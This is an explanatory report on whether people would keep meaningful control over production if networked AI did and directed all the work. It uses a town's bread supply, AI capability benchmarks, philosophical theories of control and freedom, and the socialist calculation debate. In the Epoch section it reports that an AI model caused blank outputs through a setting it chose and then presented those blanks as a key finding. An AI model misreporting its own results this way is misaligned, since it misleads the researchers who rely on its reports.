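# Would People Still Control Production if Networked AI Did and Directed the Work?

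## What is the scenario, and how much of it exists already?

In a total automation economy, no human takes part in making goods or managing their production. Economists have studied the idea with formal models. It has become a more practical subject since companies began giving paid work to AI agents, programs that use tools such as a web browser or a payment account to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. In the fullest version, these agents belong to a networked AI system, a set of programs and machines that share information and act together, whether one organization runs them or several. The system farms, manufactures and delivers goods. It also decides what to make and how, and keeps a model of what each person needs.

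Writers disagree about whether people would still control production in such an economy. Some expect human influence to gradually disappear once nobody needs human work, while others expect ownership, spending and voting to preserve it. No such economy exists. The scenario is a projection from parts that exist today, some much more complete than others.

### One loaf of bread

Suppose networked AI ran a small town's bread supply. On Monday a program forecasts how many loaves the town will eat on Thursday. It uses each household's past purchases, the weather, the school calendar, and facts that people have given their personal agents, such as that a child cannot eat gluten or that guests are coming. A scheduling program compares the forecast with the flour in store and orders more from a mill that runs without staff. The mill's wheat comes from fields that driverless machines sowed months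 earlier, based on a much rougher forecast. Before dawn on Thursday, machines mix, bake and slice the bread, and cameras detect the burnt loaves. Small vehicles deliver the rest from door to door while software charges each household's account. The forecasting program then uses the complaints and the number of unsold loaves to make next week's forecast.

For the chain to have no human step, machines must also do all the work it depends on, including making and repairing the ovens, generating the electricity and maintaining the software.

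Production is turning inputs into goods and services and delivering them. Capital is the lasting equipment used in production, such as ovens, vans and mills, and here it also includes AI programs and the chips that run them. Allocation is deciding which resources go to which uses and who receives the results. For example, a tonne of wheat can become bread, cattle feed or fuel, and the bread can go to the highest bidders or be divided equally among households.

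The labour share is the part of the income from production that people receive as pay for work. If a loaf sells for $3 and $1.80 of that goes to wages at the farm, mill, bakery and shop, the labour share is 60 percent. If no people worked at any of these steps, the labour share would be zero, and the whole $3, minus taxes, would go to whoever owns the machines, land and software.

An objective is the quantity that a system maximises, including the weight it gives to each good or person. Even a perfect forecasting program does not settle what the objective should be. Suppose the Thursday forecast centres on 1,000 loaves and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. If a wasted loaf counts as being as bad as a missing one, the bakery should bake 1,000. If a missing loaf counts as nine times as bad, it should bake about 1,128, so that demand exceeds supply on only one day in ten.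 The forecast and the ovens are the same in both cases, so the extra 128 loaves come entirely from the weights, which somebody has to choose or leave a machine to choose.

### Three functions that come apart

In the scenario, AI takes over three functions in the bread chain. It does the work of kneading, driving, billing and coding. It directs the work by deciding what to make, how much and by what method, and giving the orders. It also models what people need by predicting what a particular person would choose or require. A computer model that does this for one person is called a preference model.

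Doing the work, directing it and predicting what individuals want can each be automated without the others. A modern industrial bakery can run with very few workers while a human manager fills in the day's order sheet. In delivery apps, software assigns each trip and sets the pay, and a person does the driving. A supermarket can use loyalty-card data to predict a family's next basket fairly well while human staff stack the shelves and a human buyer decides what to stock. A system could also do and direct all the work without information about any individual customer, by making more of whatever sold out last week.

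*The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) makes a related distinction between automation and agentic transformation. In automation, machines or software replace or assist people in particular tasks. Agentic transformation begins when software takes part in selecting, sequencing, carrying out and checking economic action. On this account, a firm can use a good deal of AI and still delegate no economically meaningful decisions to it. Likewise, in a society that automated only the labour, people would still decide what to produce.

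### Doing the work

Machines have gone furthest in writing software. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in its 2026 stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Code per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. As Infobae pointed out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the filing does not define a "contribution", which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or give a figure for how much of the code goes into use without human corrections. The 90 percent therefore measures Claude's share of the code writing, and the share of the work that would still get done without the engineers is probably smaller.

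METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, which have checkable answers.

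OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, found lower success rates when it tested its agents on its own researchers' tasks. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Success rates ranged from 79 percent at monitoring training runs to 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

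A model manages 27 hours in one test while agents fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs in the other, partly because the tests measure time differently. METR counts the hours a generally skilled programmer would need, and the writer Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Dividing 27 hours by ten gives a result close to OpenAI's figure. A gap remains at a stricter standard, though. Naam estimates that the longest tasks on which agents succeed 80 percent of the time take about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for faulty tools and ambiguous instructions) and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. The stricter standard is surely the relevant one for a bread supply, and even a supply that worked four days in five would be poor.

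AI agents can finish a smaller share of work outside software, but that share is rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

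Making bread also takes physical work. Factories have used robots for decades, and Gondauri and Batiashvili count these as a stock of physical capacity, since most of them repeat fixed motions and cannot be assumed to act autonomously. General-purpose models that steer a robot through unfamiliar rooms are much newer. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested nine of them on ten household and industrial tasks, using a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reported in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine earned full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, but grasping was a persistent weakness. None of them got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials.

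Some of that weakness may lie outside the models. Laurente-Ticong notes that in a separate experiment with physical robot arms, better control software alone raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five attempts in ten to ten in ten. It also cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the AI cost per attempt from about $164 to about $13, which is still very expensive for such a simple task.

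### Directing the work

AI has taken over less of the direction of work than of the labour. Anthropic's engineers increasingly "direct and review", according to the filing, so AI does more of the coding while people still decide what it works on. TechRadar reported in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* that OpenAI's agents are still bad at research judgement and experiment planning, among other things, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to fix.

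METR tested models' judgement directly by asking them to design new AI evaluations. Its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The most careful test of AI against an ordinary workplace standard comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the criteria they apply to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The leading models averaged 65 percent in October. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so that 22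 percent of the runs could return nothing, and then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models under test. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but a reviewer would expect them not to mistake the resulting blanks for a finding.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported average scores of 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, and no model met the staff standard on any task. A partial score overstates how useful the work is, because someone still has to find and fix the faults. But when the score gets high enough, the task passes to the machine all at once. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that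 step.

People have also experimented with handing over all of the direction. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes telling an AI model to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of human time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and set up a newsletter for equipment salespeople about public building projects. The human provided little more than the objective.

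### Modelling what people need

Personal agents that shop for their users reached the mass market in 2026. Meta's Muse is free and, according to The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies*, can search the internet, negotiate deals, complete transactions and make phone calls. It competes with OpenAI's Dots and xAI's Grok Bot. A shopping agent needs some information about its user's tastes and budget, which makes it an early and partial preference model.

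In the bread scenario, the forecasts from such models go directly into the bakery's schedule. Today's agents mostly act as buyers in an ordinary market, and a baker learns about their orders in the same way as any other order. It is hard to say how much economic decision-making has passed to them. Gondauri and Batiashvili note that there are not yet comparable worldwide data on delegated AI tasks or on how often people override them.

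### Jobs, and the distance still to go

The employment evidence is mixed on whether machines are already displacing people on a large scale. The Straits Times describes agents replacing workers inside firms. Gondauri and Batiashvili use World Economic Forum projections to 2030 and find large numbers of jobs both appearing and disappearing, which fits people moving between tasks better than work vanishing.

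Anthropic has automated much of its own work. It had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. Over the same period its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, so revenue per employee rose about fifteenfold. In April 2026 the value of the company's own use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, overtook its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. One fast-growing AI company is weak evidence about businesses such as bakeries, but it shows that headcount alone is a poor guide to the labour share, because a firm can hire quickly while human work becomes a smaller part of what it runs on.

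Those who expect the full scenario soon rely heavily on extending the exponential curves. Going from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires a little over six doublings, which would take less than two years at METR's current rate. Naam objects that the 80 percent horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than such forecasts imply. Much depends on whether progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to other tasks. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind many of the gains in coding and mathematics, rewards a model for success, so it works best where a computer can verify success quickly. Much of the bread chain can be checked this way. A camera can detect a burnt loaf and a door sensor can record whether a loaf arrived, but there is no such check for whether the town should have had more bread and less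 cattle feed.

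## What would make human control over production meaningful?

A person or a program has to decide whether a town's wheat becomes bread or cattle feed. Someone could sit in the bakery's control room with a stop button and have no influence over that decision. Having a human somewhere in the chain is therefore a poor sign of control. The most careful thinking about what else is needed has come from people concerned about weapons.

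### From weapons to a theory of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, through the British campaign group Article 36. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) argued for a rule of international law requiring meaningful human control over every individual attack. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for a UN meeting in Geneva, started from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. Its second premise was that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer's prompt, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive control. By the same reasoning, a bakery manager who approves the day's schedule each morning because the screen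 shows a green tick does not have substantive control over the work.

Campaigners and diplomats soon used the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying what people were supposed to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), listed some candidates: the weapon system as a whole, its critical functions, or each attack. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, insisted on control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

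That demand does not carry over unchanged to an economy. People don't want to approve every loaf of bread, and a burnt one is easy to replace. They have to control production mostly at the level of overall operations, through the objective and the rules. But a few economic decisions look more like attacks. The case for having a human decide whether a program should stop sending insulin to a particular diabetic is about as strong as the case for having a human decide on a missile strike.

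By 2018 the phrase "meaningful human control" had wide support but no agreed meaning. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) was an attempt to supply a theory. It draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control their actions when the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own. If an agoraphobic sees someone across the street who needs help but cannot go out, the process behind their behavior isn't responding to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons well, but through a process that isn't their own. In the paper, a machine counts as part of the process through which people act, which leads to two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

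One proposed condition for meaningful human control is tracking, which requires a system's behaviour to change with the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. A system can have a perfect record and still fail this condition, because tracking also depends on what it would do in different circumstances. For example, an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies got its test pictures right by relying on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

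The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. In one of the paper's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is malicious, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no one has both kinds of understanding.

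Neither condition requires a human to be operating the system when it acts. The philosophers reject the view that a human must make a decision shortly before each attack. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because the commander has control over it.

### A factory, then an economy

Suppose an automated bakery learns from its sales. It bakes 1,000 loaves every Thursday and sells them all, so it records a demand for 1,000, whether the town wanted 1,000 or 1,400. The bakery wastes nothing and its forecasts always come true, but they track only its own past output. To learn what the town wants, it would have to bake too much now and then or count the people who go home without bread.

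Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that changing the surroundings can also help. A driverless car that copes badly with cyclists can stay under control if it has its own lane. Likewise, a bakery whose cameras cannot reliably spot flour dust could make its gluten-free loaves in a separate building.

Tracking also depends on what counts as a person's reason. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes the reasons people act on from the reasons they really have. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain acts on a reason, but has no real reason to take it. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful control means tracking the reasons people really have. In the bakery, this helps a parent who orders an ordinary loaf in the mistaken belief that it is gluten-free, since a good system would query the order. The principle is more worrying for a planner in charge of everything, because a machine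 entitled to act on people's real reasons against their stated ones could overrule anybody about anything.

Tracing works well enough in a single bakery, where the plant manager knows that the flour sensors drift in damp weather, signed the maintenance contract, and will have to answer to the town if the bread makes people ill. If the town worried about this, it could train and license its bakery managers, roughly as the two philosophers recommend for users of automated cars.

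Tracing an outcome to one person no longer works in a whole economy, where the problem of the programmers and the commanders recurs with thousands of parties. Suppose a town has no bread on Thursday. The mill ran short because a fuel company's purchasing agent outbid it for wheat. The agent did so because a cold-weather forecast had raised the expected price of heating, just when a repair at a gas terminal had been delayed by a week. Each operator understands their own program and answers for it, but none of them could have foreseen the bread shortage.

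Putting one planner in charge would not make human control meaningful, because a minister for planning could accept responsibility for everything but could not understand millions of interdependent decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list of six things a general would need to weigh before launching one autonomous weapon, from its accuracy to its resistance to tampering, and they doubt that commanders can weigh them all in practice.

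People can still have a weaker form of control, in which they answer for the objective, for each large component, and for the decision to connect the components. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this to some extent, since they count laws and social practices as part of what keeps a system under control. But this weaker form leaves nobody answerable for a result that comes from combining different people's rules, even if each rule is sensible on its own.

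Tracking has the opposite weakness in an economy, where it is too easy to satisfy. The definition requires only that the reasons belong to relevant humans and doesn't specify who they are, so an economy that followed one billionaire's wishes could track human reasons very closely.

### The planner that guesses correctly

Political philosophers say more about whose wishes should count and why. Their theories lead to different conclusions about an imaginary planner that always delivers exactly the bread, clothes and medicine each household would have chosen, without ever asking or receiving an order.

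The economist Amartya Sen examined the idea that freedom consists in control in *Liberty as Control* (1982). A year later he concluded that it is "inadequate" to see liberty only in terms of who is exercising control. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) defends that conclusion, with some additions, and discusses cases taken from Sen. In one, doctors withhold a treatment that an unconscious patient had not wanted, although they think this lowers the chance of recovery. In another, police prevent muggings on behalf of people who never gave them an order. In both cases what happens depends on what the person would have chosen, and Sen counts that as an indirect form of liberty. The planner seems to provide a great deal of this indirect liberty.

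Two further conditions make that much less certain. Pettit stresses that people must get what they prefer *because* they prefer it. Sen holds that they must also have been able to get something else if they had preferred that. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. The planner's perfect record could come from a machine that follows people's wants as they change, one that has only ever made white bread in a town that happens to like it, or one that has spent years nudging the town's tastes towards whatever is cheapest to bake. Only the first gives people indirect liberty, and the delivery records cannot show which machine the town has. To find out, someone would have to watch what happens when tastes change for reasons the planner did not cause.

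Even that machine leaves each household with a single option. In standard consumer theory, this is no loss. Economists describe a shopper's opportunities as a budget set, all the bundles of goods the shopper can afford, and value the set by its best bundle. A shopper left with only the bundle they would have picked is therefore exactly as well off as before. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, objects that this confuses how much freedom people have with how much it benefits them. The set has clearly shrunk, whether or not the loss matters. Someone who sees no value in choosing as such could accept Sen's objection and still prefer the planner because it saves time spent shopping.

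The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen's emphasis on freedom implied an "athletic" ideal, in which good things count only if people strive for them. Pettit replies that this freedom requires no effort. It depends on a person's preference being decisive, which is possible even while the person is asleep.

#### The kindly master

Pettit then asks what the preference depends on. An oil-rich ruler might spend his income providing his poor subjects with food centres, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and flights to the best hospitals abroad, any of which they could decline. They would live well and get what they prefer, but only for as long as he felt like it, and if his favour depended on flattery, they would have to learn to flatter him.

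The tradition that Pettit calls republican would consider them unfree because it defines freedom as the absence of domination. People are dominated when someone has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that person never uses it. A kind master's servants are therefore unfree even if he leaves them alone. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already dominates its users in this sense.

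Even a kindly AI planner is a master if people cannot get rid of it. On Pettit's account, the planner may act on guesses about people's wishes without asking them, provided that they would step in and change the arrangement if the guesses stopped matching. *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* calls this virtual control, as opposed to active control. If two towns had identical planners and identical bread, but only one could dismiss its planner, only that town would be free.

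Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the argument to a benevolent superintelligence. He compares people living under one to pets, which are still pets when their owners are kind. People could not overthrow a machine far cleverer than they are, so they would lose the final check that citizens have on any government. In his view, building the machine so that it could never want to harm anyone would not help much, because fixing its motives would also fix its idea of what is good for people, which may come to differ from their own.

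In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same tradition. They argue that domination requires an agent with a will, which an automated system lacks, so replacing officials with automation should make people freer. People have to be polite to a police officer with a vague power to search them, because he might act on a dislike, but they don't have to be polite to a red-light camera. Sparks and Jayaram accept that a system can carry the will of whoever built it, as when a bank's lending algorithm encodes the bankers' interests. They therefore require that the people's representatives adopt the system, that citizens can contest its decisions, and that it gives weight only to considerations everyone can accept.

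This argument seems right about cameras but less helpful about the planner, because it relies partly on systems that apply rules without any discretion. A planner that guesses what millions of people want uses discretion constantly. People can also have no master and still lack control, as when a village depends on rain for its harvest.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, applies Sparrow's reasoning to God. If he exists, God could also interfere in human lives at will, and nobody could remove him. If such dependence is bad enough to make a friendly superintelligence unwelcome, people who value republican freedom should also hope that God does not exist. Anyone who hopes that he does has to reject one of Sparrow's premises, perhaps by deciding that being dominated is not always so bad.

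That is a serious point about priorities, and Pettit grants that grovelling to the ruler may be better than starving. But the God in Luck's comparison is good by definition. A planner would be good only if whoever paid its engineers wanted it to be good and the engineers succeeded. If either condition fails, a town that cannot dismiss its planner has no remedy.

#### Directing production together

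Sen and Pettit are mostly concerned with the people whom production affects, while Karl Marx was thinking of the people who produce and wanted them to direct production jointly. Sen quotes Marx's hope that people would bring the conditions of individual development "under their own control", in a society where a person could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and criticise after dinner. *Marx and Sen on Freedom* compares Marx's ideal of free conscious activity with what Sen calls agency, which includes forming objectives and having them realised.

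By this standard, the planner fails even if it correctly guesses and provides what the townspeople want and they could dismiss it tomorrow, because they have never formed a common purpose for their fields and ovens.

A fully automated economy has no producers left to direct the work. Some Marxists saw the disappearance of work as the goal. According to Allmer, Arslan and Fuchs (2024), in *Critical Perspectives on Digital Capitalism*, the French writer André Gorz wanted automation to cut necessary work to a few hours a day, leaving people time for their own activities. Radovan Richta, writing around the Prague Spring of 1968, wanted computers to be part of the material basis of a democratic socialism, and noted that they would make participation a harder problem.

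If machines did all the work, people would have to direct production as citizens, since they could no longer do it as workers. This would require many meetings. Pettit pokes fun at theories of democracy that keep everyone in permanent debate, and most people would presumably rather not vote on everyday goods such as flour. But with all work automated, they would have time to take part.

### Five tests

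Each of these theories identifies a failure that the others miss. Together they suggest five tests, and from here on "meaningful control" means control that passes all five. This grouping is the report's own, although *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) comes close. It defines meaningful agency as the practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This does not require people to supervise every action. The paper leaves open how this influence is divided among people, which the test called spread addresses.

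| Test | What must be true | Main origin | The planner that guesses correctly and never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Output changes when what people want changes | Tracking; Sen's indirect liberty | Passes if its guesses follow changing wants |
| Authority | People can set and alter the objective | Marx | Fails, since it takes no instructions |
| Insight | People can find out what the system is doing and why | Tracing; Roff and Moyes | Fails unless it explains itself |
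| Reversibility | People can stop the system, replace it or take over from it | Pettit; Sparrow | Depends on whether the town can dismiss it |
| Spread | Many people share control | The ruler with the oil money | Depends on who built it and can change it |

Responsiveness and authority are easy to confuse. The bakery in the earlier example made more or fewer loaves depending on the weight it gave to a missing loaf, but with either weight it could respond promptly to changes in the town's appetite. Authority depends on who chose the weight.

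Insight is a relaxed version of tracing. It relies on auditors, courts, journalists and engineers who can each find out a part, rather than on one person who understands everything. They will miss some failures that arise only from how the parts combine.

The tests can also conflict. If any household could stop the bakery, a single one could cut off the whole town's bread, but if stopping it took unanimous consent, it would be almost impossible to stop. If voters with authority over the planner's objective tell it to cut sugar, it will respond less to people who like cake. All five tests can be met to different degrees, and how much of each is enough is a matter of judgement, as Pettit also concedes about independence from the powerful.

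None of these conditions guarantees a good result, since a town in full control of its wheat can vote to feed it to cattle and regret the decision by spring.

### If nobody controls production now

A natural objection is that people have no control over production to lose. Nobody decides how much bread a modern country eats or what it costs. The price results from millions of separate decisions by farmers, traders, bakers and shoppers, so replacing that process with a machine takes control away from no one.

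The premise is largely true, and it counts against tracing as a standard. Nobody both understands why a loaf of bread costs what it does and is accountable for the price. If control required such a person, people have not controlled production in any large economy. The five tests require ways for people to change what happens, not a controller, and a process that nobody directs can have many such ways. For example, if shoppers stop buying white bread, shops will stock less of it within weeks without any official knowing.

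The objection has more force for people whose needs have little influence on production today. Sen notes that many of the major modern famines happened while food was fairly plentiful, sometimes at its most plentiful. Landless labourers, herders and fishermen starved because they had nothing left to exchange for food, though nobody had interfered with them or broken a rule. Output did not respond to what they wanted, or even to what they needed to stay alive. A planner that fed them without asking would have been much better for them, and any comparison between today's economy and an automated one has to include such people.

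### The present baseline

People now influence production in five main ways, none of which reaches very far alone.

Spending is the quickest and most detailed way for people to show what they want produced. A shop can learn from a Saturday's sales that people want seeded rolls. But a household with ten times the budget can have about ten times the influence, and shoppers can choose only among the things on offer. Even people with equal incomes can't all do the same things with what they buy. Sen gives the example of a bicycle, which helps a disabled person get about much less than it helps someone else.

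People can also refuse to work, which gives them leverage because production needs their labor. Allmer and colleagues mention the workers who protested over conditions at Foxconn's iPhone plant in Zhengzhou during the pandemic, and the warehouse workers who founded the Amazon Labor Union in 2021.

Ownership is the most direct form of control. The owner of a bakery can switch it to cakes, raise prices, or close it, and can set its objective within the law. But ownership spreads control unevenly, because some people own a great deal and many own almost nothing.

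Voting spreads control most widely because everyone has one vote, but it expresses what people want most vaguely because that vote has to cover bread, schools and war. Pettit describes how it can work without citizens choosing any particular policy. Governments avoid some actions because they fear the public's reaction. Activists whom the public tacitly accepts as representatives, such as those in the consumer movement, press the public's case. Rules can also expose people in government to the effects of their own laws, so that they lose when the governed do.

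Regulation turns those pressures into limits on what every producer may do, such as what may go into flour. Governments have sometimes gone much further and taken over allocation. In England and Wales, life expectancy rose by 1.2 to 4.1 years in most decades between 1901 and 1960. In the decades of the two world wars it rose faster, by about 6.5 years between 1911 and 1921, and by 6.5 years for men and 7 for women between 1941 and 1951. Sen attributes these jumps largely to rationing and the planned distribution of food and medical care, although new drugs must also have helped in the 1940s.

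A state can change who gets what within a few years, and can change it back. Sri Lanka introduced free or subsidised food for everyone in 1942, and its death rate fell from 20.6 per thousand in 1940 to 12.6 in 1950. The fall can't all be attributed to the food scheme, because a campaign against malaria and an expansion of the medical service happened in the same years. Governments cut the scheme back in 1972 and 1979.

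Each of the five ways makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. For example, a poor household has as many votes as its richest neighbour, and a baker who owns no shares can still walk out.

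## Could a machine system calculate what to produce?

Shoppers, workers, owners and governments all influence production, and prices transmit most of that influence from the shop to the bakery to the mill. A networked AI system that directed a whole economy would have to keep prices or find a substitute. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a planner could manage without prices. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt) traces that argument over a century in which the planners were mostly officials in socialist states. In a total automation economy, machines would both draw up the plan and carry it out, which would remove some of the old difficulties but not all.

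### Mises, Lange and Hayek

After the First World War, the economist Otto Neurath argued that wartime planning had shown that a government could run a complex economy from the centre, perhaps even without money. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* traces the debate to that claim. Ludwig von Mises, a colleague of Neurath's in Vienna, answered it in 1920 with an essay on economic calculation under socialism. Econlib quotes his complaint that in utopian writers' books "roast pigeons will in some way fly into the mouths of the comrades", with no explanation of how anyone would produce the promised goods.

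Mises assumed that the planners meant well and already had a list of the final goods society wanted, but they would still have to choose how to make them. Suppose a town wants 1,000 loaves, and it can bake them in gas ovens that burn a lot of fuel or in electric ovens that take more steel to build. If people trade fuel and steel, both have prices, so a baker can work out which oven is cheaper. If the state owns all the fuel and steel, nobody trades them, so they have no prices and the planners have to compare cubic metres of gas with kilos of steel. Some socialists proposed counting hours of labour instead. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) explain in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* that Mises rejected this because two loaves can take the same labour while one uses much more of a scarce natural resource.

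The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936. Enrico Barone had shown in 1908 that planners could in principle find an efficient plan by solving a large set of equations, and Lange proposed reaching the solution by trial and error. His planning board would post a price for each input, raise it if factories ran short and cut it if stocks piled up, while people still bought consumer goods and chose jobs in ordinary markets. Thirty years later he thought trial and error was out of date, because a computer could solve the equations in under a second. He called the market a "computing device of the preelectronic age". Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, quotes that line as the origin of the idea that computers could settle the matter.

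Friedrich Hayek, Mises's ally, had already granted that calculating prices this way involved no logical contradiction, but he thought anyone reassured by this had misunderstood the problem. In a 1945 essay he described it as how to use knowledge "not given to anyone in its totality". Much of what matters to production is local knowledge, facts about particular places, people and moments that those present know but cannot easily pass on. Hayek's examples include a shipper who decides on the spot how to move a cargo and a trader who earns a living from small price differences between places. In Martinelli's example, a planner might know that Sarah needs a car and how much money she has, but not that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount.

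Computerised planning of a whole economy has never had a fair test. Salvador Allende's government in Chile launched Cybersyn, a computer system for running the national economy, in 1972, but the 1973 coup ended it. Martinelli notes that such planning has existed only in theory since then.

### Bread and medicine

The theory is good, though. In 1939 the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich published a method for getting the most out of limited resources, now called linear programming, and later won a Nobel prize for it. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies his work to a fully automated economy.

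A very small economy is enough to show how the method works. It makes only bread and medicine. A unit of bread needs 2 units of energy and 1 machine-hour, and a unit of medicine needs 1 unit of energy and 2 machine-hours. Each day there are 100 units of energy and 80 machine-hours. Suppose the objective counts a unit of bread as worth 4 and a unit of medicine as worth 5. Writing *b* for bread and *m* for medicine, the planner has to

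- maximise 4*b* + 5*m*
- while keeping 2*b* + *m* at or below 100 (energy)
- and *b* + 2*m* at or below 80 (machine-hours).

If the economy makes only bread, it runs out of energy after making 50 units, with 30 machine-hours unused. If it makes only medicine, it runs out of machine-hours after making 40 units, with 60 units of energy unused. Each plan is worth 200. The best plan makes 40 units of bread and 20 of medicine, which uses up both resources and is worth 260.

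The solution also gives a shadow price for each resource, the amount by which the objective would rise if one more unit were available. With 101 units of energy, the best plan would be worth 261, so energy has a shadow price of 1. With 81 machine-hours, it would be worth 262, so a machine-hour has a shadow price of 2. At those prices, the inputs for a unit of bread cost 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and the inputs for a unit of medicine cost 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Each cost equals what the good is worth, so profit is zero on both.

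Shadow prices also let outsiders check the plan. All the energy and machine-hours together are worth 100 × 1 + 80 × 2 = 260. Since neither good is worth more than the inputs it uses up, no plan can be worth more than 260. If the machine's plan is worth 260, an auditor could confirm that it is the best plan for the machine's objective without repeating the search. This helps with insight, one of the five tests of meaningful control, but it checks only the calculation, not the numbers that went into it.

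Now suppose the values are 3 for bread and 9 for medicine.

| Plan | Worth at values 4 and 5 | Worth at values 3 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bread, no medicine | 200 | 150 |
| 40 bread, 20 medicine | **260** | 300 |
| No bread, 40 medicine | 200 | **360** |

The best plan is now 40 medicine and no bread. Energy is left over, so its shadow price falls to 0, and a machine-hour is worth 4.5. Medicine still breaks even at 9. A unit of bread is worth 3 but would use machine time worth 4.5, so the bakery stays shut. The recipes, supplies and arithmetic are the same as before, so the town goes without bread only because a person or a program changed two numbers.

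The plan also responds unevenly to those numbers. It stays at 40 and 20 as long as a unit of medicine is worth between half as much and twice as much as a unit of bread, but if medicine is worth even slightly more than that, the plan includes no bread. People who set the weights could therefore make a large change that has no effect, then a small one that ends bread production. A real town would value its first loaf far more than its fortieth, which makes the change more gradual, but then the planner needs to know how the value of bread changes with each extra loaf.

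#### Choosing the values

Kantorovich had a way to avoid choosing values, which Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, describes as clever but not satisfactory. The planners fix the proportions of the goods and then make as much as they can in those proportions, so they have to choose proportions instead of values. If they ask for two units of bread for every unit of medicine, the best plan is again 40 units of bread and 20 of medicine. If they ask for equal amounts, it is about 27 of each.

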